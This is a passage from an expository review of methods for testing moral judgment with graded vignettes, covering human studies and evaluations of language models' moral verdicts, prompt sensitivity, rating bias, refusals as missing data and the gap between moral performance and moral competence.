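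Dickinson classed people as utilitarian if they always chose to destroy fewer bonuses. Those whose earlier answers fitted that description were 13 percentage points more likely to fit it again when real money was at stake (one-tailed p = 0.003). Four other comparisons of this kind were weaker: one was not significant, two were marginal and one was significant at the 5% level. That last result could easily change in another sample, because it rests on only about 14 people who at least once left the lever alone when pulling it would have saved bonuses.

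The classification is also strict, because one careless click in 12 scenarios loses someone the label "utilitarian". People who hurry through surveys could miss the label both times, and their old answers would then predict their new ones even if morality had nothing to do with it. Dickinson's analysis partly addresses this by controlling for scores on a short test of careful reasoning. Counting the utilitarian choices from 0 to 12 would make the measure less sensitive to single slips.

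The dark personality traits that Dickinson measured, such as psychopathy and sadism, did little to predict selfish or harmful choices with real money. The mouse study had a similar result. Dickinson also cites a 2025 replication of the mouse study and describes the results of that approach as mixed. The questionnaire in the dollar experiment that Jawa Pos reported also failed to predict behaviour, but it asked about general views, while Dickinson used earlier choices in nearly the same task.

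### Norm scores and cheating

A moral score might also predict behaviour that doesn't resemble the dilemmas. Two preregistered studies tested whether CNI scores predict dishonesty. In the first, participants could lie to earn more money for themselves, and in the second they could lie for the greater good.

People who scored higher on sensitivity to norms (N) were more honest, as the researchers had predicted. This weakens the objection that N only describes patterns of answers to the dilemmas, because it was also associated with behaviour in a different activity. Carelessness could still explain the association, since people who pay little attention may score low on N and also report their results inaccurately. Sensitivity to consequences (C) did not predict lying for the greater good, where it should have mattered most. Perhaps C measures a willingness to count lives in life-and-death stories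 that doesn't extend to small sums of money.

If only N predicts cheating, the "utilitarian" score from ordinary sacrificial dilemmas would predict it less well than N alone, because that score mixes N with C. A researcher who found a weak correlation could not tell whether N or C was responsible.

### Comparing the effects of factors with real votes

The checks so far concern individuals, but researchers usually run a factorial study to learn whether a factor has the same average effect in vignettes as in real decisions. A survey can estimate that average effect accurately even if it predicts individuals badly, because random errors in people's answers tend to cancel out in an average.

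The best-known comparison of survey answers with real behaviour uses Swiss referendums on citizenship. Some municipalities used to vote on individual applications, and voters received a written description of each applicant. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) described hypothetical applicants to people from the same population as the voters, using the same characteristics as the real descriptions. They then compared each characteristic's effect in several survey designs with its effect in the real votes. The closest match came from a design that showed two applicants side by side, with estimates within about 2 percentage points of the real effects on average.

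This is strong evidence that people can respond to several factors in a survey much as they do in a real decision. But the real decision was unusually similar to a survey, because Swiss voters read a short description and marked a ballot in private, almost exactly as the respondents did. A driver approaching a yellow light has no written description to read. The result therefore applies best to moral decisions that people make from files, such as ranking patients for a transplant or reviewing applications for aid. It is much less relevant to decisions that involve fear, physical effort or a victim who is physically present.

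Voters may favour applicants from some countries out of prejudice, and a survey that reproduces that prejudice passes this test. This is the right standard for predicting votes, but a researcher who wants to know what people consider fair would need to ask them that directly, and should expect their answers to differ from their votes.

### Comparing graded and binary tests directly

These studies don't show whether graded tests predict behaviour better than binary ones. The mouse study used ratings of stark dilemmas and the payoff study used yes/no answers to graded situations, but they also differ in the stakes, the delay and the behaviour. An experiment could test this by giving the same scenarios to two randomly assigned groups, one answering yes or no and the other on a scale, and then having both groups make the same real decision.

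A study that gave ratings to one group and yes/no questions to another would have to be very large to show which format predicts behaviour better. Suppose ratings correlate with the behaviour at 0.30 and yes/no answers at 0.24, which is the loss expected from recording approval as an evenly split yes or no. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 3,750 people per group. Giving each person both formats a few weeks apart, in random order, would require far fewer people, because differences between individuals would affect both correlations in much the same way. Observing several decisions per person instead of one would also measure behaviour more reliably, making both correlations larger and the gap between them easier to detect.

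## Giving graded scenarios to language models

Recruiting thousands of people for an experiment is expensive, but a language model can answer thousands of questions for a few dollars. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) sent 3,000 requests to five models for about $30. However, a thousand answers from one model still come from a single respondent. The model's training data may also include the scenario and its usual answer, and its verdict may depend on details of the request that are unrelated to the story.

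A test that allows for this has six steps:

1. Write new vignettes.
2. Fix the rating question.
3. Send each prompt (the text that the model receives) several times.
4. Vary the wording and the order of the parts.
5. Record refusals and other missing answers.
6. Compare the ratings with human ones.

### New vignettes

Madur's 100 scenarios included 15 classic dilemmas, such as trolley problems. In the switch case, all five models called pulling the lever permissible and labelled their reason utilitarian. Madur warns that the models may have memorised the standard answer, since textbooks, blogs and research papers all discuss the case.

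van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, reduced this risk by using 2,939 posts from early 2025. The posts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The protection wears off, though, because later models may have trained on both the posts and the replies.

Published vignettes have human ratings that new ones lack, but a model may have seen them in training. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes material from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, published in 2015, as do Zhang and colleagues. To test whether prior exposure matters, a researcher can write several new versions of a published vignette, with the same factor levels but different settings. In a new version of the trolley problem, for example, an engineer could divert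 poisonous gas from a room with five people into a room with one. If a model rates pulling the lever in the original a 9 but its ratings of the new versions average 6, its answer to the trolley problem is a poor guide to how it judges such trade-offs in general.

The researcher should also choose the vignettes before seeing any answers, because otherwise it is easy to drop the items that don't fit the hypothesis. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), annotators who had seen no model output decided which items to keep.

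### The rating question

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) has models rate how morally acceptable an act is with a single whole number from 0 (totally unacceptable) to 10 (totally acceptable). The study uses 48 versions of this rating question because a model might favour high numbers or agree with whatever the question suggests.

Reversing the scale is a quick check for a model's tendency to give high numbers. Suppose a model rates an act 7 for acceptability and 6 for unacceptability. If the two scales are exact opposites, the ratings should add up to 10, but they add up to 13. Half of the 3-point excess is the tendency's effect on each rating, so subtracting 1.5 from the 7 gives a corrected acceptability of 5.5.

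The rest of the prompt also matters. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) showed models three versions of a situation together, one neutral and two with added emotions, and told them to consider how much the emotions changed the act's acceptability. A model could easily take this as a hint that the ratings should differ. Putting each version in a separate conversation avoids the hint.

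### Repeating the prompt

Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave each post to four models three times and asked who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. They then edited the text or the instructions and counted how many verdicts changed.

| Model | Verdicts differed across three identical runs | Flips after surface edits | Flips after a change in point of view | Flips when the explanation came first |
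|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% |

The surface edits removed a sentence, added an irrelevant one or changed a detail such as the weather. They flipped 7.5% of verdicts on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of this to noise, because the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of posts even without edits.

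But the two percentages measure different things. The 8.3% is the share of posts on which any of three runs disagreed, while the 7.5% is how often one new run differed from the most common earlier verdict. If each run has a small probability q of differing from the usual verdict, three runs will disagree about 3q of the time, but one new run will differ from the usual verdict only about q of the time. GPT-4.1's three runs disagreed on 3.9% of posts, so noise alone would flip about 1.3% of its verdicts, or roughly twice that if the inconsistent posts were close calls. The model flipped 7.3% of its verdicts, so surface edits do have an effect, but a small one.

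### Varying the wording and order

Point of view matters more. Retelling a post in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and rewriting it as a first-person dilemma without the forum's jargon flipped 21.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and found that all preserved the core conflict.

A flip may be reasonable, because a first-person account gives one side of a quarrel and a sensible reader may discount it, while a third-person account can sound like established fact. But if people rate a story told in the first person and the model rates it in the third, a difference between their ratings may come from the narration.

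Asking models to explain before giving a verdict changed 22.8% of their verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate block of standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that these prompt changes matter more than changes to the story, but they tested prompt changes and story changes on different mixes of posts. The posts for the order test included equal numbers of all four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable, so the order test would probably have changed fewer verdicts on the full set.

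The largest change came from giving the models only the story, with no instruction to judge. The share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. A chatbot that criticises a narrator in a test may therefore be much gentler with a user who just describes the same quarrel. More than half the verdicts changed, although some of those changes are classification errors. Another model sorted the free answers into categories, and two people who sorted a sample agreed on only 66.1% of the answers.

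More repeats can't make up for using a single wording. Suppose a model's average rating varies between equally good wordings with a standard deviation of 1 point, and between runs of the same wording with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the overall average is:

√(1² / wordings + 0.5² / total runs)

With one wording and 100 runs, this is 1.00 point, but it falls to 0.32 if the same number of requests is split into ten wordings with ten runs each.

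It would take 320 requests to test the eight yellow-light vignettes with two points of view, two positions for the explanation, two scale directions and five repeats of each combination. At Madur's price, that would cost about $3.

### Thinking before answering

Many models have a thinking mode, in which they generate text before the answer. Madur tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking on and off. Each model gave a binary verdict on each scenario three times. Agreement between the models was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

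With thinking off, the models disagreed on 21 of the 100 scenarios. On these 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed with thinking off and 6.7 with it on. Madur treats this as a tentative sign that thinking narrows disagreement. But he selected these scenarios because the models had disagreed about them, and some of that disagreement was probably due to chance, so agreement would tend to rise in a second round even without thinking. On the other 79, where all the models had agreed, agreement could only fall, and it did on four. A second round without thinking would show how much of the rise is due to thinking.

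Thinking changed 1% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Claude was at the low end, but it averaged only 33 tokens (words or parts of words) of thinking per answer, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Claude's result is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of longer thinking.

Thinking at length doesn't remove the sensitivity to instructions either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models, and 19.4% of the models' verdicts still flipped.

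### Missing answers

Models sometimes refuse to answer, say that it depends, or return text that the researcher's software can't read. In Madur's study, 37 of the 3,000 requests failed or returned unreadable output, too few to matter much. But in the Reddit study, when the models received only the story, 21% of their answers contained no verdict.

Leaving out missing answers can bias a comparison. Suppose a model rates a caring parent's driving 100 times, with an average of 7. It rates an abusive parent's driving 60 times, with an average of 3, and refuses 40 times, so the gap appears to be 4 points. If the model would have given a 1 each time it refused, the abusive parent's average would be 2.2 and the gap 4.8. If it would have given a 5, the gap would be 3.2. The researcher should report the number of refusals for each vignette and the range of possible gaps. Recording refusals as the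 midpoint of the scale would be worse, because it treats a refusal to answer as a judgment that the act is moderately acceptable.

### Do forced choices add up to a ranking?

Many tests of language models use forced choices and combine them into a ranking of values. Such a ranking only makes sense if the choices are *transitive*, meaning that a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C also judges A worse than C.

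Wasson and colleagues tested this with violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical safety. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, judged which violation was worse in each of the 21 pairs. Each model did this at six levels of severity and with the pairs in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. The researchers read the probability each model assigned to each answer instead of repeating the prompts. This method is precise, but they had to turn off the models' thinking and leave out Claude, which doesn't provide these probabilities.

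In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices formed a consistent ranking. In just eight of those, the model also favoured the higher-ranked violation at least 90% of the time in every pair. Wasson and colleagues see this as partial and unstable structure. But the models' choices are far from random, since random answers would form a ranking only 0.24% of the time. There are 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) ways to answer 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them form a ranking.

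A perfect ranking may not reflect moral judgment alone, though. If the principles always appear in the same sequence, a model that always picks the violation listed first can also produce one. Swapping the order would reverse that model's ranking. Something close to this happened with Grok in one set, where physical care fell from first place to sixth.

The order changed the ranking in 26 of 30 comparisons. This count overstates the effect of order, because one changed pair is enough to alter a ranking. If swapping the order reversed about one pair in eleven, independently of the others, around 26 of 30 rankings would change.

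When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For three of the four, this ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. A small example shows how this can happen:

| Probability of judging | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
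| B worse than C | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| A worse than C | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Both sets are circular, but the average gives the ranking A, B, C. Wasson and colleagues call such a ranking an artefact of averaging. That is too strong, because averaging over both orders also cancels out a preference for whichever option comes first. An averaged ranking can describe a model's general tendency, but it shouldn't be used to predict a particular choice. Even the tendency may reflect severity rather than principles, since human raters had rated the physical-care violations as more severe than the loyalty violations at every level.

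Zhang and colleagues found that models' choices between single acts mostly predicted their choices between people described by two acts, except that all ten models gave extra weight to an extreme virtue. They also gave 25 participants five choices in which one person had an extreme virtue and a minor wrong and the other had two minor virtues. The participants agreed with the models' overall ranking in 62.4% of these choices, compared with 91.2% when one of the two was clearly better.

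All ten models favoured the same person in each of the five pairs, so they seem more uniform than people. But this compares rankings that summarise hundreds of a model's choices with single human choices. The extreme virtue gave only a small average advantage, so a model's choices might also be split if it judged such a pair repeatedly. Neither people nor models could call a pair equal, which a rating would have allowed.

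### Moral goodness and other kinds

A rating may also reflect something other than the quality being rated. For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about good and bad deeds and made four versions of each, with increasingly bad grammar. People rated either the morality or the grammar from −10 to +10, with about 41 ratings per sentence. The two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

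In some models, grammar ratings were clearly related to the morality of what the sentence described. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. Qwen rated a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 for grammar, and another about paying for clean water projects 9.29. The researchers found this problem mainly in models with publicly available weights.

Morality affected the grammar ratings, but grammar hardly affected the moral ratings, which correlated with human ones at 0.97 for Qwen. This is reassuring for moral ratings but a problem for manipulation checks, because a model's rating of how serious an accident was may partly reflect how cruel the driver was. A control question with a known answer, such as how fast the car was going, would help to detect this.

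The models also mixed up morality and price. Each sentence mentioned a background object, such as a nurse's watch in a sentence about the narrator donating a kidney. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings but only 0.24 with the objects' real prices. This evidence is weaker because the prompt asked for the economic value of the whole sentence, which could reasonably include the kidney. The researchers also compared the ratings with shop prices rather than with human answers to the same question.

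### The same story in nine languages

In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six models to rate acts, such as paying an official informally for a permit, on a scale from 1 to 5. He asked in languages ranging from Danish to Bengali, and expected models to be more tolerant of bypassing the rules in languages whose speakers live with less reliable institutions.

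The first study collected 48,128 ratings of stories that described the institutions explicitly and found no support for this. The second study left the state of the institutions unclear in some stories. Ratings of those stories differed more between languages than ratings of private conflicts did, but the preregistered comparison with the explicit stories was not significant (p = 0.086). The differences also did not reliably follow the quality of institutions across all nine languages (p = 0.206). The link appeared only in an exploratory analysis that excluded Chinese, and excluding a language that doesn't fit can easily produce a pattern.

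The differences were small in any case. For the ambiguous stories, the standard deviation between languages ranged from 0.04 to 0.34 points.

Translation can itself create differences between languages. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) therefore wrote its questions separately in each language instead of translating them, and excluded 71 faulty translations of its stories. Negative questions are a particular risk because a "yes" in reply to "Isn't this wrong?" can mean opposite things in different languages. A numerical scale with labelled ends avoids this problem.

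### Does the answer format change the conclusion?

In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models could choose a selfish option, a generous one or a balanced one. Every model chose the balanced option every time. The models' answers differed only after the researchers removed that option, so that a model had to choose, for instance, whether a friend should keep all of $100 or donate all of it.

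*Mind the Gap* (2026) found a similar pattern in 24 models. When they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences, between 48.2% and 100% of their answers were neutral. The study left these answers out because ties would have made its rankings unusable. That is reasonable, but the neutral answers are also a finding.

To tell whether such models are evasive or just agree with most people, we need to know what people choose when given the same options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gives one group of people two options and another group four, including a compromise.

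Researchers disagree about the general effect of forced choice on models. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which cultural differences grew when models could answer freely, and another in which multiple-choice and open answers were fairly consistent. The effect probably depends on the question, as it does here:

| Study | Answer format | What another format could change |
|---|---|---|
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | categories of fault | a rating would show whether a flip was a large change or a small one |
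| Madur | binary verdict | a rating could reveal effects of thinking that are too small to change the verdict |
| Wasson and colleagues | forced choice | separate ratings always form a ranking, so the test of transitivity would disappear |
| Zhang and colleagues | forced choice | ratings would allow ties |
| Cho and colleagues | −10 to +10 | a forced choice between two equally grammatical sentences could exaggerate a slight moral influence |
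| Powdthavee | 1 to 5 | yes/no answers would hide most of the differences between languages |

### Correlation is not agreement

Suppose people give three acts average ratings of 3, 5 and 7. All the models in this table correlate perfectly with them:

| Model's ratings | Correlation | Average difference | Slope | Average size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 9 | 1.00 | +2 | 1 | 2.00 |
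| 1, 5, 9 | 1.00 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The first model rates every act 2 points too leniently. The second exaggerates the differences between acts, and the third understates them. Correlation doesn't detect these errors because it isn't affected by the average or the spread of the ratings. The slope measures how much the model's rating changes when the human rating rises by 1 point.

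Correlations also depend on how much the ratings vary across the chosen acts. If human averages have a standard deviation of 3 points and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation is 3/√(3² + 1²) = 0.95. If the researcher keeps only contested cases, whose averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, the same errors give a correlation of 0.71. Almost any model will therefore get a high correlation on a set that runs from shouting at a waiter to serious violence. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) discusses a well-known correlation of 0.95 between people and GPT-3.5 across 464 scenarios ranging from mild to severe.

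Matthew Grizzard and colleagues argue that ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgment. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), they compared two models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were high, but ChatGPT's ratings differed clearly from the human ones in 52 situations. It tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

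The models were text-davinci-003 (2022) and GPT-4o (2024), so these gaps may be larger or smaller in current models. The argument about correlation does not depend on which model is tested.

The researchers also criticise ChatGPT for using few distinct scores, nine for one model and 16 for the other, while the human ratings had 57. This criticism is less convincing because the human ratings are averages over hundreds of people, which can take almost any value even if each person gives a whole number. A fairer comparison would first average each model's ratings over many runs and wordings.

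A researcher should therefore report the average difference, the slope and the average error along with the correlation. *StereoTales* (2026) gives the slope and intercept for each of 23 models that rated how harmful stereotypes are. The models' average ratings were more spread out than the human ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.76 compared with 0.59.

Matching the average rating of each vignette isn't enough for a factorial study, which measures how each factor changes the ratings. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), people chose to break a rule 56.8% of the time, and adding a personal relationship to the story raised this by 12.2 percentage points. A model could match the 56.8% without responding to the relationship.

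Rescaling cannot correct every difference either. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that most models ranked people's moral character much as humans did but attributed different motives to the people being judged. Adding or subtracting points would bring the averages closer but would not change which motives a model connects with bad character.

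### Whose ratings?

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that most tests check whether models match human judgments. The results of these tests depend on which humans the researchers asked.

People may not have a shared view for models to match. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes a trolley problem with three options, given to students who spoke both Persian and English. 26.9% of them would push the man, 34% would flip the switch and 39.2% would do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude both chose to flip the switch.

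A model that always flips the switch would agree with a randomly chosen student 34% of the time, and one that always does nothing would agree 39% of the time. A model that reproduced the students' split would agree only 34% of the time (0.269² + 0.34² + 0.392²). A model therefore scores higher on individual agreement by always giving the most common answer than by matching the students' range of answers. If the aim is to represent that range, researchers should compare the whole distributions instead.

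A model's distance from the human average is easier to interpret when compared with that of individual people. If people's ratings of a vignette are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, their average distance from the mean is about 1.6 points (0.80 × 2). A model that misses the mean by 1 point is then closer to it than most people are, even if a large study finds the difference highly statistically significant.

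The right comparison group depends on what the model is for. A model that stands in for survey respondents should match the population surveyed. For a model that advises patients, the views of patients and doctors matter more than those of Reddit users. When human ratings contain a prejudice, a model that departs from them may be better.

### Is it the same test for a model?

When people condemn a disloyal act more than an unfair one, psychologists may conclude that they value loyalty more than fairness. Drawing the same conclusion about a language model needs new support. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that they took each vignette's severity and principle from human raters and did not check whether the models classified the vignettes the same way.

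Agreement between two tests of the same value would be some evidence that they measure it. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about abstract moral values and a set of concrete violations to judge. Both models were fairly consistent within each test but contradicted themselves between the two. Their questionnaire answers, though consistent, did not predict how they judged particular acts. These models are old, so newer ones need to be tested separately.

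People contradict their stated values too, so a human group should answer the questionnaire and rate the violations as well. If the questionnaire predicts people's ratings but not the model's, it measures something in people that it doesn't measure in the model.

Before interpreting a model's verdicts on the yellow-light scenario, the researcher should also run a manipulation check for each factor, in separate conversations. If the model rates the abusive parent as unkind and also rates her driving lower, the result at least has the same form as the human one. If it gives a lower rating to every vignette containing the word "abusive", even one where the parent campaigns against abusive drivers, the test is measuring the model's reaction to the word.

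## Telling moral reasoning from moral verdicts

A respondent who gives a lower rating to every vignette containing the word "abusive" will often agree with one who thinks each case through, because people described as abusive usually have done something wrong. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they reached the verdict in the same way.

If the woman who promised to help a friend move house leaves because her father has chest pain, a respondent might rate her leaving a 9 out of 10. The respondent may have weighed the promise against the danger to the woman's father, or may instead have reacted to the words "chest pain" or remembered a similar story and its usual answer.

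*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *moral performance*, the ability to give appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, which requires basing those answers on morally relevant considerations. The difference matters most in new situations, where a cue that worked in the test may be missing or misleading. UAB, a co-author's university, gives the example of relying on a model to decide who gets an organ transplant.

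Matching human answers isn't enough to establish moral competence. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares matching them to predicting how people answer mathematical questions. A perfect predictor would reproduce common mistakes, such as saying that division always makes a number smaller, and wouldn't need to understand any mathematics.

### Four vignettes and two respondents

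Although a single rating reveals little about the process behind it, a pattern of ratings can reveal more. Suppose a researcher varies two things in the moving story. The father has either a cold or chest pain, which matters morally. The friend either does or doesn't joke that his heavy sofa is "an emergency", which doesn't. Clara and David rate how acceptable it is for the woman to leave:

| Father's condition | Friend says "emergency" | Clara | David |
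|---|---|---|---|
| cold | no | 3 | 3 |
| cold | yes | 3 | 9 |
| chest pain | no | 9 | 3 |
| chest pain | yes | 9 | 9 |

Clara and David rate the first and last vignettes identically. Their ratings of the other two show that Clara responds to the father's condition and David to the word "emergency". The main effect of the illness is 6 points for Clara and 0 for David, while the main effect of the word is 0 for Clara and 6 points for David.

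Clara's pattern can be much stronger evidence of weighing reasons than one right verdict is. Suppose the researcher initially thinks a respondent is equally likely to be weighing reasons or following a cue, and that 90% of weighers and 80% of cue-followers would get an ordinary vignette right. One right verdict then raises the probability of weighing from 50% to only 53%, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8). If 90% of weighers but only 15% of cue-followers would show Clara's pattern, seeing it raises the probability from 50% to 86%, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.15).

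The pattern rules out only cues that the researcher varied. Clara might be reacting to the words "chest pain", so another vignette could describe a father who is grey, sweating and unable to lift his left arm, without using those words. In another, he could have chest pain from a pulled muscle that a doctor has already examined.

Clara might also follow a rule that a family emergency always overrides a promise. To test whether she weighs the two, the researcher has to vary the friend's need as well. If the father only has a cold, and the friend has to be out of his flat by noon and can't lift anything after an operation, Clara's rating should fall below 3.

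Deciding which factors are irrelevant is itself a moral judgment. Rain matters to whether the woman may leave if the friend's furniture is standing on the pavement, even though it seems irrelevant at first. A respondent whose rating changes with the weather may have noticed something the researcher missed.

Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory tests. They also note that moral decisions should depend on many moral and non-moral considerations, whose importance changes with the context, and that people around the world hold different moral views. So even a competent respondent may not produce the pattern the researcher expects.

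### Inferring a method from the stakes

In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) used changes in ratings to infer which method people relied on. They hypothesized that people follow simple rules when little is at stake and think harder when a better answer is worth the effort.

In one story, a doctor faces a queue of ten patients, and the first in line is never the sickest. The simple rule is first come, first served, and the more demanding method is to compare everyone's symptoms. Symptoms range from mild to moderate in the low-stakes version and from moderate to severe in the high-stakes version.

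In the other story, a stranger offers Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue. The simple rule is to leave other people's property alone. The more demanding method is *virtual bargaining*, which means working out what the neighbours would agree to if Hank could ask them.

Each of the 200 participants read one version of one story and rated two actions from 1 to 7. GPT-4 answered each question 50 times:

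| Action | People, low stakes | People, high stakes | GPT-4, low stakes | GPT-4, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient in line | 5.6 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Carry out the stranger's request | 4.4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

People became more willing to break both rules when the stakes were higher, as the hypothesis predicts. But they may not have changed methods, because someone who always weighs the fairness of a queue against the harm of waiting would also approve of queue-jumping more when the patients are sicker.

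Participants' suggestions about how much Hank should give his neighbours are better evidence. With $5 million on offer, many wanted him to share about half, as he might in a fair bargain. With $50,000, the amounts varied more, and many were small enough to be compensation for the damage. But splitting money evenly is also a familiar rule of thumb, so some participants may have suggested it without much thought.

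Limiting people's time, as Wu and colleagues suggest, would test the role of effort more directly. Recording which patients' symptoms people look at, and for how long, would also help. If people switch methods, they should read more of the list when the stakes are high. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which moral process people use, so effort may be only part of the explanation.

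GPT-4's ratings in the queue story moved in the same direction as people's, but when asked who should go first, it always chose the first patient in line. This fits its ratings, because even with high stakes it rated treating the first patient 6.5 and treating someone else 4.8. The ratings therefore showed a sensitivity to the stakes that the choice did not. The two other models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B, responded much less consistently to the stakes. All three models date from 2023, and each was tested with only one wording of the questions, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

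### Who notices what matters?

In all of these stories, someone has already picked out the relevant facts. A real morning might include the father's call, an unpaid parking ticket, an argument about a lamp and a neighbour's barking dog. The woman would have to notice that one remark in the call matters more than everything else.

Kilov and colleagues describe how vignette writers do this noticing for respondents. The writers leave out background clutter and anything striking but irrelevant, use verbs such as "steal" and "lie" that already imply a judgment, and end with an explicit question about what to do. Respondents also assume a writer mentions facts for a reason, so they treat whatever remains as important.

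To find out how much this helps language models, the researchers divided moral reasoning into five tasks:

1. identifying the relevant features
2. weighting them
3. explaining why they matter
4. reaching a conclusion
5. saying what further information would help

Six models and a group of non-experts did these tasks for 12 published vignettes. Then 590 assessors each compared one pair of answers for each of five vignettes and chose the better answer on each task.

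In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 new vignettes with less morally loaded language and with the relevant features placed among irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers. The table shows how often each model's list of relevant features would beat the human one, calculated from the published estimates:

| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
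| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

On the published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than the non-experts on any of the five tasks. On the new ones, three models did worse at identifying which features mattered, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting them. No model differed clearly from the non-experts in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion.

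The researchers had chosen the best available human answer for each vignette, so the "human" answers were better than typical ones. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second less striking. Both experiments selected answers this way, so the selection can't explain why the results changed. The second set of vignettes was noisier and less loaded, but it was also new, so the models may have done worse because they hadn't seen similar cases in training. Testing them on tidy and cluttered versions of the same new vignettes would separate the effect of clutter from that of novelty.

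The philosophers did no better than the non-experts on any task. Perhaps they have no advantage in everyday cases, or perhaps they have one that the assessors couldn't recognise. On average, 73% of the assessors in the second experiment agreed on the winner of a comparison. That is only about nine points above the average majority that coin flips would produce with eight or nine assessors per comparison, which is about 64%.

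### A thousand dilemmas with distractions

The same research group has since reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) built a test called MORPH-1K from 1,000 dilemmas written by GPT-5.4. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each dilemma, then repeated the task with a distraction: a short emotional or neutral story, irrelevant details in the dilemma itself, or an unrelated chat.

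The researchers compared each model's lists with one another to avoid needing human graders. An embedding model turned each feature into a series of numbers, so that features with similar meanings got similar numbers. Lists for unrelated dilemmas had an average similarity score of 0.61 out of a maximum of 1, while lists for the clean and distracted versions of the same dilemma scored between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what most of them were about.

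The results don't include how similar a model's two lists would be if it saw the same clean dilemma twice. Nemotron 3 Super's lists had a similarity of about 0.80 with distractions and 0.63 for unrelated dilemmas. If two clean runs would score 0.85, the model kept 77% of the possible similarity above the level for unrelated dilemmas, or (0.80 − 0.63) / (0.85 − 0.63). If they would score 0.95, it kept only 53%.

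An average similarity can also hide a serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of the moving story without distractions but leaves out the father's chest pain with them. If the other nine features match at 0.90 and the closest match for the chest pain is 0.60, the average is 0.87. That is higher than the average of any model in the study, even though the model missed the fact that should decide the case.

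Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could also get a perfect score by giving the same generic list every time, so they recommend occasionally checking the lists' quality. A much weaker model did score close to the level for unrelated dilemmas in several conditions, so the measure can detect large failures.

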